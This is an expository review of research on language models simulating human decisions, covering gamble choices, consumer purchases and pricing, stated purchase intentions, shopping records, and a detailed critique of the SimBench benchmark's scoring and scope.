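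Participants in choices13k read the odds and answered each problem five times with feedback, whereas the models received only the description. Some of the human departures from expected value may therefore be reactions to recent wins and losses, information the models did not have.

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge the odds for themselves. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone in uncertain wind, sort patients by urgency and invest in a changing market. Each participant first rated the risk and then chose how boldly to act. Most models were consistently cautious or consistently bold across the three tasks, but the models' attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's.

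Far fewer studies compare models with people whose pay depended on their choices. Ge and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, so their pay did not depend on which gamble they picked. The human estimates that Wang and colleagues used come from an experiment in which people played for real money, but the participants were Vietnamese villagers, a very specific population to compare a chatbot with. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine a person's winnings or an AI system's computing power, although the models themselves received nothing. Most models became more cautious in at least some cases.

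People generally take fewer risks when the money is real, especially when there is a lot of it. A simulation that takes more risks than people do in hypothetical choices would probably be even further from their choices with real money.

### Training on human gambles

A model can predict choices between gambles much better after training on human choices. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 13,100 problems from choices13k and tested it on 1,462 others. They tried three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, the method used for Centaur (whose training also included gambling tasks), and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its reasoning led to the right percentages of people choosing each gamble.

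| | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12.0 |
| Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 12.2 |
| Best specialised neural network | 0.0113 | 10.6 |
| Prospect theory with a neural network | 0.0204 | 14.3 |

The three training methods did about equally well. Their errors were far smaller than the 40-point errors of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of problems. The specialised network from earlier research was more accurate still, but it requires the amounts and probabilities as numbers, while a language model can read a description.

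The reinforcement-learning version wrote several hundred words of reasoning before each prediction, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't in itself make a model too rational. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human percentages in the training data with the choices of a perfect expected-value maximiser, the model learned to reason like one. This kind of training evidently teaches a model to reason toward whatever pattern the data contain.

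The test problems were new to the model, but they came from the same dataset as the training problems, with the same format and the same sort of participants. Success on them doesn't show that the model could predict how people choose a pension or decide whether to have surgery.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on kinds of task missing from its training. They also found that ordinary assistant training makes predictions slightly worse in every domain they examined, and that the gap has widened with newer models. Shapira and colleagues, however, had found that assistant-trained models did better than base models on one-shot lotteries. It is therefore unclear whether base or assistant models are the better starting point for simulating choices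 between gambles. Digital twins, which are usually built on assistant models, also tend to be too rational.

Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can also give a model whatever attitude to risk its developer wants. The developer still has to know which attitude to aim for, and the right one for financial decisions may be wrong for medical ones, because someone who willingly risks their savings may avoid any risk to their health.

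## Buying and other consumer choices

A purchase involves more than the few amounts and probabilities that define a gamble in an experiment. Shoppers have budgets, prefer certain brands, buy many of the same things every week, and can leave without buying anything. A simulated shopper could therefore choose sensibly between two products but still spend far too much in total, switch brands too easily, or barely change its purchases when prices rise.

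Purchases are especially useful to researchers because shops keep records of them, but few tests of simulated consumers have used those records. Most have relied on theories of consumer choice or on surveys that ask people what they would buy.

### Treats and routine purchases

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. They started from a theory in which product j, with quality q and price p, has the value

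u_j = α_Q q_j − α_P p_j

The weights α_Q and α_P measure how much the shopper attends to quality and to price. Someone choosing between a standard and a fancy jar of jam takes the fancy one if its extra quality times α_Q is greater than its extra price times α_P.

According to the theory, the weight people give to price and quality depends on which past purchases the current one resembles. Jam seems like a treat in an organic farm shop, so quality matters more and price matters less than for the same jam in a convenience store, where it is part of the routine shopping. When a purchase feels like a treat, people should therefore choose the premium product more often and react less to its price and more to its quality.

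The researchers put a short cue before each question to suggest one situation or the other. In one pair of cues, the shopper either had just earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase. In another, the money came from a gift card or a checking account. They used five pairs of cues and 100 products. To measure the weights, the researchers also varied the price and the described quality of the premium version.

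All 12 models chose the premium product more often with the treat cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often as with the routine cues. The researchers could estimate the weights on price and quality for ten of the models. These models became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue type. In another 62%, only one of the two weights changed as predicted, and in 12% both changed the wrong way.

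A model can get the choice rate right and the response to price wrong. As an invented example, suppose the fancy jam is 20 points better than the standard one and costs $2 more. The table uses the choice rule from the section on gambles, with β = 1.

| | α_Q | α_P | Choose fancy jam at $2 extra | Choose fancy jam at $3 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase, people and model | 0.02 | 0.6 | 31% | 20% |
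| Treat, people | 0.04 | 0.2 | 60% | 55% |
| Treat, model | 0.08 | 0.6 | 60% | 45% |

At the original price, the treat cue has the same effect on the people and the model. But the cue makes people less sensitive to price, while it only makes the model give more weight to quality. If the fancy jam goes from $5 to $6, its maker's revenue from 100 customers shopping for a treat rises from $300 to $330. The simulation predicts a fall to $270, so a maker relying on it would wrongly keep the price at $5.

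The models' default behaviour could also distort a forecast, because without any cue they chose the premium product nearly as often as with a treat cue. A simulated shopper whose prompt doesn't mention the occasion may already be buying as if for a treat. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the cues. Step-by-step reasoning produced the predicted change in both weights in all four Qwen models tested, but only for the cue that came close to telling them to think about enjoyment or practicality.

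No people answered these questions, so the models are compared with the theory, which Shleifer helped to develop, and with earlier human studies that used different questions. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how often the models agree with people, who might not follow the theory for every cue either. The models do react to the cues in the expected direction, whereas digital twins have failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of a product makes people more likely to choose the better one.

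### What a price implies

A model can infer other details of a shopping situation from the price it is given. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 supermarket products at 11 different prices, from zero to twice the usual price. About 1,000 Americans answered the same kind of question. As expected, fewer people said they would buy a product when it cost more. But the model's simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell, even when the unrealistic price of zero was excluded.

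To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase of it and for a competing product, as well as a later expiry date. If a cola costs $8 instead of $4 but the model also fills in $8 for the rival brand, the cola no longer looks expensive.

These assumptions are reasonable in everyday life, where a high price often means an expensive shop or a general rise in prices. But they answer the wrong question. In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates

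P(purchase | price)

which is how often people buy when they happen to find the product at that price. A shop considering a price rise needs

P(purchase | do(price))

which is how often they would buy if the shop set that price and changed nothing else. In an experiment with people, choosing the price at random can't change what a participant paid last week. A simulated shopper exists only in the prompt, so anything the prompt leaves out can change along with the price.

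Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated demand curve, but too much detail causes a different problem. When the prompt also fixed the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Mentioning the competitor's price made it decisive, although real shoppers often don't check it. In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30, and the errors first shrank and then grew.

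Describing the experiment to the model worked better. The new prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer would see only one price. This reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Part of the gain may have come from the prompt also telling the model to act as an expert in predicting customers rather than as a customer.

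Rewording the prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of buying from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still far too large for setting a price. Training the model on people's answers about other types of product reduced the error to 13 points, or 11 when the prompts in both training and testing described the random prices. As with gambles, training on human choices helped far more than rewording the prompt.

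### Stated purchase intentions

The people in that pricing experiment only said whether they would buy. Companies ask similar questions before they launch a product, and some would like to ask simulated consumers instead. The best-known evidence that this works comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. It used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product.

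When the researchers gave GPT-4o a persona and asked it for a number, it nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. They then let it answer in words and turned the words into ratings. Another program converts the answer into a long list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating. Answers close in meaning have similar lists. The probability of each rating r is then

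p(r) ∝ similarity to statement r − lowest of the five similarities

Suppose an answer such as "I'd probably buy it" has similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60 to the reference statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives probabilities of 40% for a 4, 33% for a 5, 20% for a 3 and 7% for a 2. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

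With this method the distribution of GPT-4o's ratings came much closer to the human one, and the simulation reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. That figure is easy to misread. The average ratings of the 57 products were all close to 4, so even a second sample of people would have ranked them somewhat differently. To estimate how differently, the researchers repeatedly split the participants in each survey into two random halves and correlated the products' average ratings between the halves. The simulation's score is

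ρ = correlation between model and people / correlation between two halves of the people

If the halves correlated at 0.70 and the model correlated with people at 0.63, for example, the score would be 90%.

The 90% measures how well the model ranks product ideas by average interest, compared with how well another group of people would rank them. It doesn't mean that the model is right about 90% of people or 90% of purchases. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between products. The simulated averages were far more spread out than the human ones, so anyone using them to judge how much more popular one product would be than another would overestimate the gap.

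The products were only ideas that nobody could buy yet, and shoppers may be no better than voters at predicting their own behaviour. The ranking might still help a company decide which ideas to develop, if the products people say they like best are also the ones they buy most.

The method did surprisingly well for that purpose. The language model scored 88%, while a standard machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys scored only 65% on the other half. The language model had no such training, but the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others.

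Removing the demographic details from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts brought the distribution of its ratings even closer to the human one but cut its ranking score from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers now liked nearly everything, as the real ones did, but their ratings were a worse guide to which products people preferred. A company that chose its prompt by how realistic the ratings looked would have chosen the one that was worse at ranking products.

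### Consistent but wrong

A study of plant-based meat by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr shows that a second simulated sample is a poor benchmark, unlike a second human sample. According to *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on their research network's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), they ran the same 123-variable survey three times, a week apart, with people and with simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They generated 21 simulated datasets.

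Three ways of generating respondents differed in how many checks for consistency between waves their results passed. The simplest, asking for a whole batch in one prompt, passed 59%. Building respondents one after another passed 75%. The best method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, passed 86%, almost the same as the 87% for people.

But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved it much less. A company that ran the best simulation twice would get similar answers and might reasonably but wrongly take this as a sign of accuracy.

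This is compatible with the Colgate-Palmolive result. Maier and colleagues mainly tested one question, using a method they had tuned to their surveys, and succeeded mostly at ranking products. Jahn and colleagues compared a wider range of results, including opinions of the products, personal characteristics and the relationships between variables. A simulation could rank plant-based burgers correctly and still be wrong about who would eat them.

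Other surveys suggest that simulated consumers often like and buy products more than real consumers do. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, written for Verasight, Morris and Leff tested simulated consumers on the coffee market and found an average error of 19.8 percentage points. The simulation produced far too many heavy coffee drinkers and brand purchases. The benchmark was a survey of real people, so some of the error could come from people misreporting how much coffee they buy.

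Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found that simulated people were also too positive about cultural items. They combined tastes in the wrong ways too. Their tastes were too strongly linked to gender and race, and the links to social class were out of date. A streaming service that based its recommendations on such a sample could easily end up relying on stereotypes.

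### Receipts and shopping logs

Tests of language models against real purchases are rare, as Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) note in *Seeing Like a Shopper*. The main ones cover groceries and online shopping, and involve researchers at companies that run online shops or sell simulation tools. No comparable test exists for purchases such as cars, which a household buys too seldom to leave a useful record of its habits.

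Kim and colleagues simulated American households in a virtual supermarket, using Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each household's persona included how often it had bought each type of product over 39 weeks and which product it usually chose. The model was given pictures of the shelves and chose what to buy, and the researchers compared its baskets with the household's real purchases over the next 14 weeks. On average, a product category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's later trips, compared with 28.8% for a category in one of the household's own earlier baskets.

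The simulation therefore predicted these purchases about as well as repeating an old shopping trip. This is a respectable result, but much of the accuracy comes from households buying the same things out of habit. A shop that has a household's records can predict routine purchases such as milk and bread without a language model. To be useful, the model would have to predict well where the records don't help, such as with new customers, new products or new prices.

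Language models show some promise for simulating new customers. When the personas contained only a description of the household and the average purchases of its age group, the simulated differences between groups correlated with the real ones at 0.30 and 0.25 in two samples, compared with 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 other households. Without any Russian or Taiwanese purchase records, the models also partly predicted which groups of Russian customers buy more alcohol (a correlation of 0.56), and they estimated that Taiwanese customers who live far from the shop buy 1.30 times as many items per trip as those who live nearby. The real ratio was 1.33. These datasets are public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of the patterns, although guessing that people stock up when the shop is far away requires little special knowledge.

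The evidence on prices is weaker. The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand,

E = percentage change in quantity sold / percentage change in price

The simulated shoppers had a price elasticity of −1.09, so a 1% price rise reduced sales by about 1.1%. This falls between two real-world figures, −0.70 for items at Walmart and an average of −2.62 across published studies. That range is so wide that a simulated elasticity inside it could easily lead a shop to the wrong pricing decision, because raising the price increases revenue at −0.70 but reduces it at −2.62.

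The models' response to price also depended on what the prompt said about money. In a separate test with pictures of 12 products on a shelf, price had no measurable effect on any of the three models' choices, although they could read the price tags almost perfectly. When the prompt described a budget shopper, the price elasticities were −2.28, −2.69 and −5.64. Real shoppers react to prices without being reminded of their budget, and a researcher who adds that reminder partly determines how strongly the simulated shoppers react.

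The models' choices depended partly on shelf position and on the letters the researchers had assigned to the products. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by between 2.3 and 8.8. Placing it on the top shelf rather than the bottom multiplied the odds by about 1.9 to 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people. A company testing a new package could therefore mistake the effect of its position or letter for popularity. Kim and colleagues reduced these errors by moving the products and letters around, estimating the effect of each position and letter, and subtracting it.

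The virtual supermarket runs on software that Lee (2026) describes in *TwinStore*. In his own validation, the mix of products on simulated receipts differed from that on households' real receipts by 0.017 to 0.018, on a measure where 0 means identical. The households' own mix had changed by 0.012 over time. For unplanned purchases, the model rates the shopper's interest in a product from 0 to 10, and a fixed rule turns the rating into a probability of buying. In the version Kim and colleagues used, a rating of 8 for a product at eye level leads to a purchase 40% of the time. The number of impulse purchases therefore depends heavily on a setting that people chose, not just on the model's ratings.

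Models can also be trained on purchase records. Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Large Behavior Model*, trained a model for the company Amity on about 160,000 transactions by 1,500 customers, then tested whether it could predict which products a customer would buy. The model did little better than chance when the prompt had no information about similar purchases. A list of similar products the customer had bought raised its accuracy to about 60%, and a line stating how similar the new product was to past purchases raised it to 95.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 73.4% with the same line.

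The trained model seems to rely mostly on the line giving the similarity, which ordinary software can calculate from the records. A simple rule based on that similarity alone might predict nearly as well.

Online shops record even more than receipts do, including each search and click. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, 4,432 of which ended in a purchase. Given everything a shopper had done so far, the best model without special training predicted the exact next action 11.9% of the time. A small Qwen model trained on other sessions reached 17.3%. The test is very strict, because a prediction must match the exact product clicked or the exact words typed. The models, which are now old, read a simplified text version of each page without the pictures.

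Predicting whether a session would end in a purchase is a fairer test. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases the model predicted. The best untrained model scored 20% and the best trained one 34%. About 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the same was true of the test sessions, a program that always predicted a purchase would have scored about 24%, more than any untrained model.

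The untrained models also bought too often. People searched nearly three times per session on average, for instance correcting "disney gift" to "disney gift card", and usually left without buying. The models tended to keep the results of their first search, narrow them with filters and buy something. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models do this because they are trained and tested in ways that reward completing a task.

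Predicting each step of a shopping session more accurately won't necessarily make the predicted total sales more accurate. If every session has a 14% chance of ending in a purchase, a model that always picks the most likely outcome predicts no sales. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, therefore trained a model on whole sessions from real online shoppers. They rewarded it for matching the number of clicks, additions to the basket and purchases, and for choosing similar types of product, even if it did so in a different order. This seems a better goal for a shop that wants to forecast sales, because the forecast depends on how many people buy each type of product, not on the order of their actions.

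## SimBench: twenty datasets on one scale

Studies of gambles, games and groceries measure success differently, so it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.64 on gambles is better than a 13-point error on groceries. Hu and colleagues built SimBench to allow such comparisons. They took 20 existing datasets, turned every question into multiple choice and scored 45 models on all of them with the same metric. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

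In some questions, people make a decision, such as which of two gambles to take or which group a self-driving car should spare. In others, they describe their own opinions or personality, or judge something such as a joke or a chatbot's reply. The rest have correct answers, such as whether Emily Dickinson was a famous poet, and the model has to predict how many people get them wrong.

The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 7,167 test cases about broad populations, which the prompt describes only briefly, for example as American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The second contains 6,343 test cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and draws on only five large opinion surveys.

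### How the score works

The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share. With P for the human distribution, Q for the model's and U for the uniform one, its simple form is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, one as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. In the earlier example, people split 80/20 on a question and the model predicts 60/40. The total variation distance between the model's prediction and people's answers is 0.2. The uniform guess, 50/50, is 0.3 away from people's answers, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.3), or about 33.

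The same error can produce very different scores. A prediction of 70/30 on that question is ten points off and scores 67. If people split 55/45 and the model predicts 65/35, it is also ten points off, but it scores −100 because the uniform guess is only five points off. If people split exactly 50/50, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each error by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset. In a dataset where that average is 25 points, the 60/40 prediction scores 20 instead of 33. This stops a few evenly split questions from dominating the results, but it's still harder to score well on a dataset where people are usually split almost evenly.

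The score measures the size of an error, so a model can get the same score by making people look too divided or too unanimous. A model that predicted 100/0 on the 80/20 question would also be 0.2 away from people and score 33, yet it would be 0.5 away from the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues write that a score of about 40 means the model's predictions are closer to a uniform guess than to people, but that doesn't follow from the score.

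Even a perfect simulator would score below 100 on some datasets, because the human samples are small. One dataset, in which people guess whether a number fits a pattern, has about ten answers per question. If 80% of the population would say yes, the share among ten people will differ from 80% by about ten points on average. In a dataset made up of such questions, a model that always predicted 80% would score about 68.

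### The models of early 2025 and after

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.80. Its average distance from people was 0.191, so about one in five simulated people would have to switch answers to match the real ones. The uniform guess had an average distance of 0.348. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 34.52. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten that scored below 0, all with at most 13 billion parameters.

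Larger models generally scored higher. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of roughly 16 to 18 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a Llama ten times as large as the biggest one would score about 44. There were exceptions, such as Google's Gemma 3, which did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

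More reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason before answering, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. Knowledge may matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

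The benefit of model size may also be limited to the kinds of question in SimBench. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports 30 tests based on studies of people's attitudes and behavior around online security, on which smaller models often did better than larger ones. GPT-4.1 scored 50.36, the lowest of twelve models, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.96. Newer models were only modestly better than older ones.

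There seem to be no published SimBench scores for the models of 2026. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which covers economic games and personality questionnaires. It includes GPT-4.1, which was also tested on SimBench, so newer models can at least be compared with that one. On six tests that compared simulated answers or game moves with those of people, GPT-5.6 Sol was closer than GPT-4.1 to the human distribution on three and further away on three. Claude Opus 5 was closer on four, level on one and further away on one.

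Under-dispersion also persists. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the leading general-purpose models' answers had 53% to 70% of the spread of human answers, averaged over nine tasks. Some of this gap probably comes from the method, because predicting one person at a time tends to leave out rare answers. Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by asking instruction-tuned models for percentages. Scores on their test may therefore have improved more since 2025 than these results suggest, but confirming that would require running it.

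### Opinions, gambles and jokes

The overall scores combine very different results. This table gives the rounded scores of three of the best models on each dataset in the first part of the benchmark.

| Task | Test cases | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe | 500 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Opinions, United States | 500 | 67 | 64 | 61 |
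| Classic trolley dilemmas | 15 | 71 | 59 | 44 |
| Factual and reasoning questions | 114 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| General knowledge test | 500 | 53 | 44 | 58 |
| Opinions, Africa | 500 | 48 | 49 | 44 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 46 | 41 | 37 |
| Opinions, worldwide polls | 500 | 44 | 39 | 36 |
| Big Five personality test | 250 | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| Opinions, international social survey | 500 | 42 | 40 | 37 |
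| Opinions, Europe | 500 | 45 | 40 | 32 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 22 | 27 | 62 | 29 |
| Views on science | 485 | 33 | 26 | 27 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 45 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| Judging whether a number fits a pattern | 500 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Opinions, Latin America | 500 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Choices between gambles | 500 | 6 | −12 | 11 |
| Rating jokes | 136 | −19 | −8 | −16 |
| Machiavellianism | 100 | −9 | −16 | −33 |
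| Moral Machine | 500 | −38 | −48 | −28 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models simulate stated opinions better than behavioural choices. The scores mostly fit this conclusion, apart from the poor results for Latin America. But the low scores on gambles and the Moral Machine partly reflect how evenly people split. In the Moral Machine, for example, people spare pedestrians over passengers only about 55% of the time. A model that predicts 75%, as GPT-4's own choices would suggest, is off by 20 points, compared with 5 for a uniform guess, so it would get −300 on the simple form of the score.

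Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on the raw distances, which don't depend on the uniform guess, controlling for the model and for how divided people were on each question. Errors were about 10 percentage points smaller on gambles than on the African opinion survey, and about 4 points smaller on the Moral Machine. Gambles and the Moral Machine offer only two options, which leaves less room for error, so this doesn't prove that models understand gambling better than politics. But it does mean that we can't infer a general weakness at predicting choices from the scores alone. Errors on jokes were 11 points larger than on the African survey, so the models really were bad at predicting what people find funny.

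The paper also lists conspiracy beliefs among the topics on which even the best models often do worse than a uniform guess, but in its own results the top five models all beat a uniform guess there, scoring between 16 and 33. An earlier draft named only jokes, Machiavellianism and the Moral Machine as examples, and all five models scored below 0 on those.

Hu and colleagues suspect that assistant training makes it harder for models to take on objectionable views. This is plausible for Machiavellianism, where people say whether they agree, for instance, that you should hide your real motives unless revealing them is useful. It is a less obvious explanation for the jokes, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 scored 62 on right-wing authoritarianism when the other four top models scored between 25 and 29.

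Their explanation that reasoning fails because it makes simulated people too rational is also doubtful. Excessive rationality should do the most damage on gambles, yet reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on them from 6 to 16. On the Moral Machine, it lowered the score from −38 to −57. The small change in the overall score therefore hid large changes in opposite directions.

The two sets of moral dilemmas show even more clearly why generalising is risky. The top five models scored between 44 and 71 on three classic trolley dilemmas and between −57 and −11 on the Moral Machine, although both sets are about who should die and both come from the same research project. The trolley problem is far more famous than any Moral Machine scenario, so contamination may explain some of the gap.

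### What instruction tuning helps and harms

Instruction tuning improved predictions where people agree and made them worse where people are sharply divided. To measure disagreement, Hu and colleagues used normalised entropy, which for k options is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. An 80/20 split has a value of 0.72.

They grouped the questions by this measure and compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at around 0.8 on the measure, or a split of about 76/24 for a question with two options. On more evenly divided questions, the base models did better.

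The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over many questions, so it is much less informative about any single question. In the regression on individual predictions, the model, the dataset and the amount of disagreement together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

The proposed mechanism depends on a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training a base model on text minimises

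D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the distribution in the text and q is the model's. If 80% of people in the text say yes and 20% say no, a model that always says yes has an infinite divergence. It therefore has to leave some probability for the minority answer.

The reinforcement learning used to train assistants minimises the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖σ), where σ is a target that favours highly rated answers. If σ is also 80/20, a model that always says yes has a divergence of only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, so the penalty for dropping the minority answer is now small.

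This can't be the full explanation, because a model that matched its target exactly would have a divergence of 0 in either direction. The target probably matters too. If raters prefer one answer, σ will be more lopsided than the opinions in the original text, so a model that matches σ exactly will still under-represent the minority.

Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the part of instruction tuning's effect that works through the entropy of the model's predictions from the rest. Tuning made the predictions less varied, which lowered scores by 1.74 points on average. Its other effects raised scores by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. This explains how the best simulators in the benchmark can be instruction-tuned even though tuning does harm on divided questions.

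The researchers attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction following. But they questioned the two kinds of model differently, using letter probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones. When they used letter probabilities for tuned models as well, the scores fell sharply, in many cases far below 0. Using the best method for each kind of model makes sense for choosing a simulator, but it means the 6.46 points combine the effect of tuning with the effect of a different questioning method.

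Tuning often lowered small models' scores overall. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 2.56 to −21.36 after tuning, while the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 15.90 to 18.32. Centaur, a Llama base model trained on human choices instead, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary assistant version.

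Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from base models in *OdysSim* because they considered assistants too agreeable and too alike. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including conversations, role-play and psychology experiments. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on their own benchmark of 23 tasks from 26.9 to 41.1, before any reinforcement learning.

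They also trained a very small model separately on each of five kinds of behaviour, such as conversation and social skills. Each version predicted its own kind best. On the other kinds, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the version trained on them. Starting from a base model may preserve variety, but data from the target domain is evidently still needed.

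### Religious and political groups

The second part of SimBench tests whether a model can predict a particular group's answers. Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for each group with its score for the general population on the same question. The top five models all scored lower for groups, by an average of 1.3 to 4.6 points.

| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
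| Political views or party | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These losses are probably larger than usual, because the researchers picked the questions on which groups differ most. But those are the questions that matter to someone studying how groups differ. The scores don't show whether the models exaggerate the differences, as Pew's digital twins did, or miss them.

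Each test case also specifies only one characteristic. The researchers avoided combinations such as young religious women because the human samples would have been too small. Most commercial silicon samples combine several characteristics in each persona, so the table may not show how accurate those samples are.

### What the entry rules leave out

Hu and colleagues looked for datasets with many participants and applied four further rules:

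- **One self-contained question at a time.** This excludes repeated games, haggling, learning from feedback, and purchases that depend on what is already in the basket.
- **Multiple-choice answers or a rating scale.** Free text, reaction times and open-ended bids don't fit.
- **English questions or validated translations.** The models read every question in English, even when the people had answered it in Spanish or Swahili, so the benchmark can't show how well they would simulate people in those languages.
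- **A licence that allows redistribution.** This excludes most commercial records and many academic surveys.

The researchers list 19 examples of datasets they rejected, 12 of them for licensing reasons. These include the General Social Survey, a standard source on American attitudes, and the Global Preferences Survey, which measures traits such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks. MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, would have added a consumer taste other than humour.

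SimBench also excluded whole kinds of evidence. It rejected the two Many Labs projects, which repeated well-known psychology experiments, and a large American programme of survey experiments because their treatment conditions were too complex. As a result, SimBench does not directly test whether a model can predict a treatment effect. It rejected Project Implicit, which measures people's unconscious associations, because that project depends on reaction times.

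Hu and colleagues also rejected MobLab's records of economic games because the records contained too few questions and lacked detailed demographics. They could have included the games, since they made exceptions for the jokes and the gambles, which have no demographic information, and included a set of only three trolley dilemmas. Huang and colleagues later built several tests from the MobLab games.

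As a result, gambles and humour have one dataset each, moral dilemmas have two from the same project, and cooperation, bargaining and purchases have none. Hu and colleagues mention economic games among the benchmark's contents, but the closest thing to one is the set of gambles, which involve no other player. The gambles are also the only task described as paying people based on their choices, with a bonus of 10% of the winnings.

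The overall score hides these gaps because every test case counts equally. Opinion surveys, including the one about science, make up 73% of the test cases (9,828 of 13,510), partly because five of them appear in both parts of the benchmark. Gambles make up less than 4%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had predicted every gamble perfectly, its overall score would have risen only from 40.8 to about 44.3. An insurer choosing between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 would see nearly equal overall scores, even though the two models are 23 points apart on gambles.

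Hu and colleagues defend the scope by arguing that no single study, or even dozens, could capture all of human behaviour. They chose tasks that behavioural scientists often study and designed SimBench so that others can add datasets. This is a fair defence of a first benchmark, but it supports the overall score less well as a measure of general simulation ability, because the missing domains aren't a random selection. The rules favour survey-like questions, on which the models do relatively well.

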